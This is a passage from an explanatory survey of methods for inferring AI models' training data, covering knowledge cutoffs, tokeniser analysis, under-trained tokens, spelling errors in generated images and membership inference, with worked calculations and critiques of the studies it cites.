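Their full results make this doubtful. Of the 35 models they tested, 11 have their first change on 19 or 26 February 2023, and those 11 come from nine companies. Nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a training phase in the same fortnight. More likely, the questions become harder at that point, or the web data that the companies share contains less about later events. The last change before a model's score collapses is better evidence of when its data ends.

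The inferred cutoff also depends on the kind of fact tested. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 monthly American economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions. By their measure, Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge ended in mid-2021, more than two years before Meta's stated cutoff and well before the last change on the news questions. Much of this difference is probably due to how often each fact appears in the training data. On average, ten news outlets had covered each story behind the news questions, whereas far fewer documents are likely to mention a particular company's share price at the end of a particular month. People also keep writing about an event for years, so a corpus will contain relatively little about the months just before its developer stopped collecting data.

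Post-training can also move the apparent cutoff. A developer may train a model to decline questions about events after an official date, even if its pretraining data covers some of those events. Gemini 2.5 Flash's last measured change was in June 2024, seven months before Google's stated cutoff, and the model declined 99% of the news questions after that point. An observer can't tell from the answers alone how much of that gap is due to missing knowledge. *TiEBe* (2025), which tests recall of world events, found that the model Sabiá-3 declined unusually many questions even about events before its stated cutoff.

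A test can also make a model's main training corpus seem more recent than it is, because the model may have learned about a recent event from another source. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a stated cutoff may cover only the pretraining data, and that human preference data collected later can leak some newer information. The system prompt can also leak newer information.

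### Concepts in different languages

Saxon and Wang (2023) applied coverage probing to languages in *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*. They asked nine image generators, in seven languages, for photographs of 193 everyday things, such as a dog, an eye or an aeroplane, and generated ten pictures for each word in each language.

To score a Spanish word, for example, they compared the ten pictures that the model made from it with the ten that it made from the English equivalent. A program turned each picture into a vector, and the score was the average similarity over all 100 pairs. DALL-E Mega, trained on English captions, averaged 81 out of 100 for English, 65 for Spanish, 64 for German and 51 for Indonesian, but only 32 for Japanese, 29 for Chinese and 28 for Hebrew.

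This score favours whichever language the researcher chooses as the reference, because words in that language are compared with their own pictures. The team used Chinese as the reference for CogView 2, a model trained on Chinese, so its high score for Chinese was partly a result of that choice. But they also measured how well each picture matched the English name of the object, and CogView 2 scored 25 for Chinese and 20 or 21 for every other language. An observer who didn't know the model's training language could have inferred it from those scores.

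The way a model fails can also suggest what was in its training data. When asked in Hebrew for an eye, DALL-E 2 repeatedly drew desert or Mediterranean scenery. Saxon and Wang think this reflects a small and unrepresentative set of Hebrew examples in the training data. The model may have associated Hebrew text with pictures of Israel without learning what the words meant.

A success is harder to interpret. DALL-E Mini's developers ostensibly trained it only on English, yet it drew dogs when asked for a big dog in Spanish or Indonesian. Stray non-English captions in the data could explain this, as could similar spellings or a component that another developer had trained on several languages. Across all the models, a concept that worked in one language tended to work in others with the same script, so a good score in Indonesian is only weak evidence of Indonesian training data.

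Some of the failures came from the test itself. In *Lost in Translation?*, Saxon, Luo and colleagues (2024) found translation errors in the test's Spanish, Japanese and Chinese word lists. If the prompt contains the wrong word, even a model that has learned the language will draw the wrong thing.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

For the strongest models, a wrong answer is poor evidence that a fact was missing from the training data. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and graded more than four million responses. They tried to distinguish whether a model stores a fact in its parameters from whether it can produce the fact when asked.

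To test whether the model had stored a fact, researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage. Two followed Wikipedia's order, such as asking where Oasis played its first concert (the Boardwalk club). The other two reversed that order, asking which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk.

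The model answered each question eight times. If g(q) is the share of gradable answers to question q that were correct, the definitions are:

- encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two storage tests
- known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four recall questions

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when they answered without reasoning first, and still failed to recall 11% to 12% with reasoning.

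The gap between encoding and recall was widest for obscure facts, which are often the ones an observer cares about. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. An observer who relied on direct questions would greatly overestimate how much obscure material was missing from its training data.

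Calderon and colleagues suggest that frontier models' difficulty with rare facts is now mostly recall, which changes how to read the older work on frequency. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts competitively, which suggested that models were failing to store them. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, describes failures on rare facts that persist despite larger models. Missing knowledge remains a better explanation for small models, since the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 had failed to encode 85% of the facts.

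Some of the gap comes from the definitions. A model needs to pass only one storage test but all four recall questions, so even random variation in its answers would make encoding look more common than knowledge. The passages, which average 116 words, may also help the model guess, even though the team tried to exclude guessable facts and turned off reasoning during the storage tests. Anyone using this method to investigate training data would want a control set of facts from pages written after training ended, to measure how often the model can get the answer from the passage alone.

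Multiple-choice questions can also reveal facts that a model can't produce unaided. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original order and 74% in reverse. When models only had to choose from a list, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones.

Reasoning also helps, but makes it less clear where an answer came from. In the models designed for it, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It also produced correct answers for 5% to 20% of the facts they apparently hadn't encoded, presumably by inference or lucky guesses. On models such as Claude Fable 5.2, where reasoning is always on, an observer cannot run the storage test in its original form.

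### Right answers without the training data

Guessing is the simplest explanation for a correct answer about something a model never saw. Pęzik and colleagues note that any model has a 50% chance of correctly answering their question about which of two named players won a tennis match. Many of the financial facts considered by Qian and colleagues are also predictable. For 47% of the numerical ones, a model could pick the right option by repeating the previous month's value, and the Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged in 78% of months. They therefore excluded the numerical facts that repetition would answer, and gave equal weight to rises, cuts and unchanged rates. Even then, GPT-5 answered correctly on 33% of the facts from after its measured cutoff that it labelled as unknown, compared with 27% expected by chance.

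A model can pass many vocabulary tests without having seen the tested wording in training, because language follows rules. A model that has seen a rare noun only in the singular can usually form the plural, and it can translate a sentence that exists nowhere in the target language. Hosted models may also search the web. To test for a particular word, an observer should choose one whose meaning can't be worked out from its parts, turn off any search tools, and include some invented words as a control.

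In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) reported that OpenAI's image generator seemed to have its own vocabulary of invented words. When they asked for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, the picture contained gibberish. They then used the gibberish as prompts, and "Vicootes" produced vegetables while "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. They suggested that the farmers were discussing birds that were spoiling their crop.

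Daras and Dimakis were more cautious in their limitations section. A longer phrase that supposedly meant insects produced images of insects only about half the time, and finding reliable phrases took a lot of experimentation. In some styles, the supposed word for birds produced flying insects. They conjectured that the component that processes the prompt happened to give these phrases vectors close to those of real words.

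The research analyst Benjamin Hilton tried to repeat the results and, according to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*, concluded that DALL-E had no secret language, or at least none that anyone had found. When he asked for talking whales, he needed repeated attempts to get readable subtitles. These read "Evve waeles", which he took to be nonsense or a misspelling of "whales". IFLScience's *Text-to-image AI has created its own secret language, researcher claims* reports that he thought the original whale example, where the gibberish had produced pictures of food, was luck. He also found that adding a phrase such as "3D render" changed what the words produced.

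The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* suggested that "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the Latin name of a family of birds, and that the model may have responded to familiar fragments of words. It also noted that the published pictures were hand-picked and that an image generator produces a picture for any prompt. These explanations are more plausible than a private vocabulary, although nobody outside OpenAI could examine the model to confirm them.

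Getting similar pictures every time from a word doesn't show that a model learned the word from captions. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) discusses "Crungus", an invented word that reliably made several image generators draw a similar creature. The paper states that the word was in no training dataset, and proposes that the model combined associations from parts of the word, such as "cr" from "crush", "ung" from "fungus" and the Latin ending "us".

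### Asking the model about its own training

Asking a model what it was trained on is much easier than testing it, but the answers are unreliable. Among the models studied by Pęzik and colleagues, 23 had a training cutoff published by their developers. Only six of these gave the same month when asked, and the other 17 all gave an earlier one. The date from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was almost three years too early.

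The errors are probably all in the same direction because a model learns about AI systems from text written before its release, which describes older models. A model trained on many mentions of a 2021 cutoff may repeat that date as its own. Even a correct answer doesn't necessarily show self-knowledge, since the developer may have put the date in the system prompt or post-training examples.

Models are also poor at reporting which individual facts they have learned. Qian and colleagues offered each possible answer twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess. Without these statements, GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of the 1,340 facts left after excluding predictable ones. Across the whole set, it claimed to know only 38%. For example, it chose the correct closing share price for Intel in January 2021, $55.51, but with the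 option saying it didn't know the value. Llama 3.3 70B made the opposite error and kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

A model's claims to know facts give some information about what it knows. GPT-4o answered correctly on 83% of the facts it claimed to know and 34% of the rest. But these claims change easily with the wording of the question. When GPT-5 was told to answer as if it were a date before the event, its claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy stayed almost the same.

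Research on other kinds of self-report gives mixed results. *Who Put the I in AI?*, a 2026 study of models' statements about consciousness, found that most of the trained self-description disappears when researchers remove the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that deployed models lack self-knowledge and describe themselves in generic terms, but leaves open whether further training could give them self-knowledge. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) is more favourable, citing studies in which models accurately described behaviours learned in training.

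Even if those studies are right, describing a learned behaviour is different from listing the documents that produced it. Predicting the next word doesn't require a model to record where each fact came from, and FalconRW could learn Wikipedia's text from pages on other sites.

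## What tokens and spelling errors show about training data and text units

An observer can often study a model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, as well as the model's answers. Developers build a tokeniser from a sample of text, and its vocabulary keeps traces of that sample. They often publish the tokeniser even when the model is closed, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate their costs. An observer can use the published file to choose which strings to try on the model, although reading the file isn't strictly black-box probing.

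Tokens also affect spelling. A model that receives "fought" as a single token isn't given the word's individual letters, and image generators with this limitation make characteristic mistakes when they draw words.

### How byte-pair encoding works

Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a method borrowed from data compression. It starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. Suppose a tiny corpus contains "rain" five times, "tin" four times, "ran" three times and "train" twice. The first four merges are:

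| Step | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + n | 11 | in |
| 2 | r + a | 10 | ra |
| 3 | ra + in | 7 | rain |
| 4 | t + in | 4 | tin |

The program recounts the pairs after every merge. At the start, "a" stood next to "i" seven times, but that pair disappears after step 1 because every "i" is now part of "in". Merging stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. To split new text, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the same order, so after these four steps "train" becomes "t" and "rain".

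The order of merges therefore records which pairs were frequent. Someone with only the list could tell that "i" and "n" occurred together at least as often as "r" and "a". If the corpus had contained "ran" five times instead of three, "ra" would have come first, with 12 occurrences.

*Train It and Forget It* (2025) notes that this merge list holds more information than the set of tokens alone, because it records the order of the merges and how each token was built. It argues that models can run without the list, so developers could leave it out. Even then, the tokens' ID numbers usually follow the merge order.

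### Working out the mix of languages and code

The 52nd merge that GPT-4o's tokeniser learned joined a semicolon to a line break, which suggests that the tokeniser's training data contained a lot of computer code. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to use thousands of such merges to estimate what percentage of the training data each type of text makes up.

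Suppose a corpus is a mixture of English and code, and α is the share of English. In equally large samples of each, "t" + "h" occurs 30 times in English and 5 times in code, a semicolon and line break 0 and 45 times, and "e" + "r" 20 and 15 times. If the tokeniser merged "th" first, then

30α + 5(1 − α) ≥ 45(1 − α)

which means that α is at least 57%. If it merged the semicolon and line break next, ahead of "er", then

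45(1 − α) ≥ 20α + 15(1 − α)

and α is at most 60%. Two merges have already narrowed the share of English to a range of three percentage points.

In general, for every step t and every competing pair p,

Σ_i α_i c_i(m_t, t) ≥ Σ_i α_i c_i(p, t)

Here α_i is the share of category i, m_t is the pair that the tokeniser merged at step t, and c_i(p, t) is how often pair p occurs in a sample of category i after all the earlier merges. The samples are not the actual training text, so some of these constraints will conflict. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow violations and use linear programming to find the shares that minimise the total violation.

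They tested this on tokenisers they had trained on known mixtures. With five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 20 points for random guessing. With five sources of mostly English text, such as books, web pages and Wikipedia, the error was larger, about 1.3 points, because these sources share most of their vocabulary. They then applied the method to published tokenisers.

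| Tokeniser | Estimated content of its corpus |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1% English, including 15.4% books |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% code, 3.2% languages other than English |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% languages other than English |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5% code, 38.8% English |
| Llama | 23.1% books |
| Mistral NeMo | 46.6% languages other than English |

The language estimates fit what the developers have disclosed. For example, OpenAI filtered GPT-2's data to keep only English. The estimates for books are more doubtful, because OpenAI collected GPT-2's data from web pages linked on Reddit and did not deliberately include books. Hayase and colleagues suggest that the pages contained more book text than OpenAI realised.

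Another possibility is that the samples of books and web pages didn't match the real training text closely enough. When the team used Wikipedia samples to analyse tokenisers trained on web text in ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points. In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) also tried the method on an equal mixture of four kinds of text, and it greatly overestimated the share of web text.

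One method uses a token's ID to estimate how common that token was in a hidden corpus. The relationship between a token's ID and its share of a corpus has a similar shape across languages and subjects, so it can be fitted on known text and then applied to the hidden corpus. In a test on SmolLM, a small open model with public training data, the estimates for the model's three data sources had an average relative error of about 6%, compared with 9% for the method of Hayase and colleagues.

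Rare tokens can point to individual websites. Suppose a string must occur 1,000 times to become a token, and it occurs 200 times on one website and 900 times in the rest of the corpus. The token will exist only if the developer included that website. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, used this idea to judge which of 4,133 websites had contributed to a tokeniser's corpus. They reached an AUC of 0.875 with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and 0.750 with 80,000. Merge order, which is useful for estimating broad proportions, added almost nothing here. The test requires the observer to train comparison tokenisers on similar text, which is easier in an experiment than with a secret corpus.

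### When the tokeniser and the model learned from different text

These methods all provide evidence about the tokeniser's corpus, which may differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of Llama's training data, while Hayase and colleagues estimated 23.1% for its tokeniser's. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists Llama's pretraining data as the tokeniser's source. Hayase and colleagues suspect instead that Meta used a different mixture with more books. Their estimate could also be wrong, and an outsider cannot tell whether it is.

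A tokenizer's training data can be a poor guide to the model's, as Llama 3 shows. Meta took GPT-3.5's 100,000 merges and added 27,744 of its own. Hayase and colleagues estimate that 48.5% of the text used to learn the added merges was in languages other than English, nearly ten times the share Meta reported for the model's training data (just over 5%). Meta presumably added those tokens because GPT-3.5's vocabulary covered other languages poorly.

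Many developers have reused an existing tokeniser. OLMo uses one that another group trained on the Pile for GPT-NeoX, so its merges are evidence about the Pile rather than OLMo's own corpus. Reuse also makes the evidence older than the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the documentation for the two open-weight models it released in 2025, their tokeniser extends the one made for GPT-4o. The inherited tokens can't contain traces of anything OpenAI collected after building the GPT-4o tokeniser.

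### Tokens that a model barely learned

When a tokenizer and a model are trained on different corpora, some tokens rarely or never appear in the model's training data. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's vocabulary. A model asked to repeat such a string may produce an unrelated word or gibberish.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find these under-trained tokens in open-weight models. A model stores a vector for each token and adjusts it when the token appears in training. Many developers also use weight decay, which steadily shrinks parameters, so an unused token's vector tends to end up close to zero. In OLMo, for which token counts were available, the vectors closely tracked how often each token had appeared. Land and Bartolo then prompted each model to repeat its most suspicious tokens, and confirmed a token as under-trained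 if the model gave it a probability below 1%. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary was confirmed as under-trained.

GPT-NeoX and OLMo share a tokeniser, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the same collection as the tokeniser. GPT-NeoX had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens among 993 candidates, and OLMo had 178. The tokens a model fails on therefore show which strings were common in the tokeniser's corpus but scarce in the model's own training data.

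Repetition tests also work on some closed models. Land and Bartolo found that Mistral's "medium" model couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. This fits evidence from a leaked early version that Mistral built the model from Llama 2 70B. Several strings from Claude 2's published tokeniser caused problems in Claude 2.1 but not in the Claude 3 models, which we would expect if Anthropic had changed tokenisers.

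Researchers can sometimes trace a strange token to its source. The developers of StarCoder2, a family of coding models, published the tokeniser's training data, and Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to one document that used run-together Latin filler text to demonstrate long variable names. Tokens for Swiss German words came from a single file of solutions to a word game. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that 44% of StarCoder2's under-trained tokens came from variable names or parts of them, which it attributes to overfitting to large code repositories. A token can therefore come from one repetitive file, so it isn't reliable evidence that the corpus contained much similar material.

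Researchers with access to the weights can also look for the opposite pattern. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) examined the matrix that Qwen2.5-1.5B uses to score possible next tokens. It found ethically concerning groups of words among the strongest patterns in the matrix and inferred that these words were over-represented in training.

### Chinese spam in OpenAI's vocabulary

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, Chinese speakers noticed strange phrases in its vocabulary. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* relays a report that more than 90 of its 100 longest Chinese tokens came from spam websites. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a panel of experts label every Chinese token longer than two characters. They classed 773, or 46.6%, as polluted, including 459 about gambling and 219 about pornography.

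They found no such tokens in the vocabulary shared by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and suggest that the corpus it was built from may have been cleaner. But that vocabulary had few long Chinese tokens at all. Llama 3's tokeniser contains all of that vocabulary's merges plus Meta's additions, yet the percentages in the study imply that it has only about 100 long Chinese tokens, compared with about 1,660 in GPT-4o's. A corpus with little Chinese could have had just as high a proportion of spam without any of the phrases being common enough to get its own token.

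Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate the amount of spam from the token IDs. On mC4, a public web collection, their method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was spam, compared with a true figure of 2.14%. For GPT-4o, they estimated that pages related to one Japanese adult film actress made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training data. As a check, they mixed such pages into the Pile at that rate and trained a tokeniser on the result. Her name received the ID 181,497, close to its ID of 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. This makes the estimate plausible, but a token's ID also depends on the rest of the corpus, and OpenAI's corpus differed from the Pile.

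The paper claims that her name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese word for "hello". Most of that ratio seems to come from the formula, which multiplies each token's frequency by its length. The name has five characters and the greeting has two, a ratio of 2.5. Their token IDs are less than 2% apart, so the method implies that they appeared about equally often.

GPT-4o repeated only 54% of the polluted tokens, compared with 96% of normal Chinese ones. GPT-4 Turbo repeated all the polluted phrases, so they aren't inherently hard to copy. Its older tokeniser splits them into smaller pieces. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the spam was in GPT-4o's pretraining data but not in its later training data. OpenAI may instead have removed much of it between building the tokeniser and training the model.

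The gpt-oss models share these tokens, and anyone can inspect the models' weights. OpenAI describes their training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* reports about 936 tokens with vectors only around 2 long, which probably never occurred in training. These were reserved tokens and bytes that normal text doesn't contain. Many spam tokens had vectors around 200 long, which suggests that they did occur in training, but that doesn't explain why their vectors were longer than those of most ordinary tokens.

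In the same investigation, GPT-5 and the gpt-oss models had four attempts at translating each of about 50 unusual Chinese tokens. GPT-5 translated some correctly every time, including phrases for watching free videos and opening a lottery account, and got others wrong every time. A correct translation is good evidence that the token appeared in the model's training data, because the model receives the whole phrase as one unit and can't work out its meaning from the characters. A wrong translation is weaker evidence that the token was absent, since the model may have seen it too rarely to learn its meaning.

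The translations don't show where OpenAI got the phrases. Models tended to do better on tokens with more search results on the code-sharing site GitHub (a correlation of 0.45). Some of the phrases appear there in spam and others in lists of words to block, so a model could have learned a pornographic phrase from one of these lists.

### Misspelled words in generated pictures

In 2022, image generators could draw a convincing shop front but often misspelled the sign. They passed the prompt through a text encoder, a language model that turns text into vectors for the component that draws the image. Most of these encoders were character-blind, meaning they received tokens without any direct information about the letters inside them.

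In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) first tested encoders without any images. They kept each encoder fixed and trained the rest of its language model, the part that writes text, to spell words from the encoder's output. The largest version of T5, a character-blind model used in Google's Imagen, spelled 66% of the most common English words correctly. ByT5, a related model that reads text byte by byte, spelled 98% correctly. The smallest T5 did worse on the most common words (14%) than on the rarest (29%). This pattern is odd for a language model but fits how BPE and similar methods split text. They usually turn common words into single tokens, which hide the letters, and leave rare words in smaller pieces.

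The team then trained five image generators on the same public pictures for the same number of steps, changing only the encoder. They asked each generator for four images of a sign bearing each of 500 words, and checked the images with text-recognition software. The character-aware generators beat the character-blind ones by at least 25 percentage points on the most common words and 30 on the rarest. The best scores were 94% on common words and 83% on rare ones.

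ByT5 and T5 also differ in their training data, but ByT5 was trained on more than 100 languages and roughly 70 times less English, which should have made it worse at English spelling. Size doesn't explain the result either, since a ByT5 encoder 43% smaller than the largest T5 still spelled much more accurately. The experiment is strong evidence that ByT5 spells better because it has access to characters.

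The kind of mistake is more informative to an outsider than the error rate. Only character-blind generators wrote "fighted" for "fought" or "accomidate" for "accommodate", errors that preserve a word's meaning or sound but not its spelling. They also misspelled at least 10% of common words in all four attempts, which the ByT5 generators never did. Dropped, repeated or merged letters occurred with both kinds of encoder, so they probably come from the component that draws the image. An observer can therefore request the same word several times to see whether the mistake persists.

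But correct spelling doesn't reveal the type of encoder. PaLM, a character-blind language model with 540 billion parameters, spelled at least 99% of English words correctly after seeing only 20 examples. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models learn spelling from pronunciation guides, alphabetical lists and typing errors on the web. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) examines the tokeniser's merge rules as another possible source of spelling knowledge, using an artificial vocabulary of tokens up to three letters long. As models have improved, spelling mistakes have become a less useful clue.

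By April 2025, GPT-4o could draw English text clearly and consistently, but it still made frequent errors on Chinese signs in complex scenes, using the wrong fonts or traditional characters where simplified ones belonged (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *GPT-ImgEval*). Yan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained it on much less Chinese than English, or that Chinese characters may be harder to draw because they are more intricate and depend more on context. They didn't test either explanation, and both predict that the model will do worse in Chinese, so its poorer performance there doesn't show which is right.

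The traditional characters slightly favour the training data as an explanation. They usually have more strokes than their simplified equivalents, so a model that had trouble only with intricate shapes should rarely draw them by mistake. A better test would compare characters that are equally common in public Chinese text but have different numbers of strokes, then characters that have similar numbers of strokes but are not equally common. If accuracy depended mainly on the number of strokes, an observer could conclude little about how much Chinese was in the training data.

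## Whether a particular text was in the training data

Tokens and spelling mistakes can show roughly what kinds of text a developer used, but an author or publisher usually wants to know whether the developer trained on a particular book or article. Membership inference is the attempt to answer that question from the model's behaviour on the text. A text from the training data is called a member, and any other text is called a non-member.

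Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that the outputs of classifiers, which sort records into categories, could reveal whether a particular record, such as a hospital discharge, had been in the training data. Language models are a harder target because they train on trillions of tokens and may process a given document only once.

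Tests for whether a single document was in the training data are very unreliable, even under better conditions than any outsider has. They work much better on collections of documents. The strongest evidence that a text was in the training data is that the model reproduces a long passage of it word for word.

### Scoring how familiar a text is

Training on a text makes it more predictable to the model. An observer measures this predictability by running the text through the model and combining the log-probabilities of its T tokens (ℓ₁ to ℓ_T) into a score.

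| Score | Calculation | Sign of membership |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | −(1/T) Σ ℓ_t | Low |
| Loss relative to compressibility | −Σ ℓ_t / compressed size of the text | Low |
| Lowest-probability tokens (Min-K%) | Average of the lowest K% of the ℓ_t | High |
| Ratio to a reference model | (1/T) Σ (ℓ_t − ℓ_t of the reference model) | High |

Suppose that a five-token passage has logprobs of −0.1, −0.3, −2.0, −0.2 and −4.4. Its average loss is 1.4. If a compression program shrinks the passage to 35 bytes, the compression-based score is the total loss divided by that size, 7.0 / 35, or 0.2. With K set to 20, Min-K% uses only the least likely token and gives −4.4. If the logprobs from a reference model average −1.7, the average log-likelihood ratio is −1.4 + 1.7, or 0.3.

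Loss alone is a poor guide because some texts, such as standard legal disclaimers, are predictable to any model. Dividing the loss by the text's compressed size partly corrects for this, since repetitive text compresses well. Min-K% is based on the assumption that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and that a text from the training data contains fewer. The ratio corrects for difficulty most directly, by comparing the model with a similar one not trained on the text.

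Like the perplexity test for dating Wikipedia text, all four scores need the probability of every token, so most of the research uses open models.

Researchers often report a test's AUC, which summarises how well it ranks members above non-members. But accusing a developer requires a test that rarely flags non-members, so the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is more relevant. To measure it, researchers set the threshold so that only 1% of non-members score above it, then calculate the share of members that do, which would be about 1% if the test were no better than chance.

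### When a test detects dates instead of training

To measure either number, researchers need texts they know to be members and others they know to be non-members. Researchers without access to the training data have often sorted texts by date. WikiMIA, for example, uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members.

A program could separate many of these articles without any access to the model by looking for mentions of 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested simple "blind" classifiers like this in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. They reliably distinguished members from non-members, and on several published benchmarks they beat the best attacks that did use the model. A high score on such a benchmark is no evidence that an attack detects whether a text was in the training data, because the attack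 may only be detecting differences in date, topic or style.

*OLMo-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tries to remove these differences. It uses the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 because that model's training data is public. The team matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. For example, OLMo 2's developers had kept only Stack Exchange posts with enough votes, so the team compared posts just above and just below that cutoff. They also discarded any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-word sequences appeared in the training data. A blind classifier then averaged an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance.

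Shi and colleagues tested 18 attacks on this benchmark, and the best two tied with an average AUC of only 0.68. One of these, among the simplest tested, measures a text's loss relative to its compressibility. Its AUC rose from 0.63 on the smallest model, with one billion parameters, to 0.72 on the largest, with 32 billion. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other material. When the team deliberately mismatched the members and non-members, AUCs changed by up to 0.42 with the same models and attacks.

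### A coin-flip experiment on OLMo 2

Even carefully matched texts can differ in ways nobody thought to check. Random assignment deals with this better than matching alone. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. The documents in each pair came from the same kind of source and had similar length and predictability. The team randomly chose one document from each pair to train on and held back the other.

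Banaei and colleagues used the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which the Allen Institute had trained on four trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a final "mid-training" stage. They repeated that stage from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced about 0.2% of the data with the chosen documents. The institute's own model, which had not been trained on those documents, served as the control.

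For each document d, they calculated how much more predictable it was to their model than to the twin:

gain(d) = average logprob in their model − average logprob in the twin

The effect of membership is the inserted document's gain minus its partner's. The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared only once. The effect averaged 0.0221 per token, so training on a document once raised the probability of its tokens by about 2% on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs.

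This is overwhelming evidence that a single exposure leaves a trace, but the effect is a poor basis for judging one document because its standard deviation across pairs was 0.0309, larger than the effect itself. The next table shows how well the test worked with different reference models. The last column gives the number of pairs needed to detect a whole collection.

| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Pairs needed |
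|---|---|---|---|
| None (best score) | 0.566 | 1.6% | not given |
| OLMo 2 before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| Official run with the data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The exact twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

Without a reference model, loss, compressibility and Min-K% all had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.53. These AUCs are lower than those in OLMo-Detect, perhaps because Shi and colleagues didn't match their texts on predictability. With the twin as the reference model, adding Min-K% to the ratio raised the AUC to 0.816, but the test still identified only 5% of members.

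If the scores of members and non-members followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.767 would correspond to catching about 10% of members. The actual figure is lower mainly because the team used one threshold for all kinds of text, and arXiv papers had unusually high scores whether or not the model had trained on them. With a separate threshold for each kind of source, the test caught 16.5% of members overall, including 52% of Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Allowing for the noise in each document's score as well raised the overall rate to 31.4%. An observer would need suitable non-members from each source to make these adjustments.

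Even a 1% false-positive rate can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose that an observer tests 1,000 documents, of which 10%, or 100, were in the training data. Using the twin and a single threshold, the test catches about four of the 100 members. It also flags 1% of the 900 non-members, which is nine documents. So only about 30% of the flagged documents are members:

0.038 × 0.10 / (0.038 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) = 0.30

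If only 0.2% of the documents were members, over 99% of the flagged documents would be non-members. If half were members, 79% of the flags would be correct, but the test would still miss more than 96% of the members.

### Detecting a collection

A newspaper that wants to know whether a developer used its archive doesn't have to identify individual articles. It can average over many of them, so that the variation between documents partly cancels out. The average effect in the OLMo 2 experiment was 0.71 standard deviations. To find a real effect 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, the number of pairs needed is about

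n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.71)² = 12.3

which rounds up to 13. The first two numbers come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. A 5% false-alarm rate is high for a serious accusation, but by the same formula about 31 pairs would reduce it to 0.1%.

These small numbers depend on having a well-matched non-member for every suspected document. Training on arXiv papers also made other arXiv papers more predictable. Papers that the team had held back gained 0.042 per token on average, nearly twice the 0.023 effect of membership. A larger collection doesn't help, because papers across the whole field become more predictable together. When the team used non-members from Stack Exchange as the comparison for 13 arXiv papers they had never inserted, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

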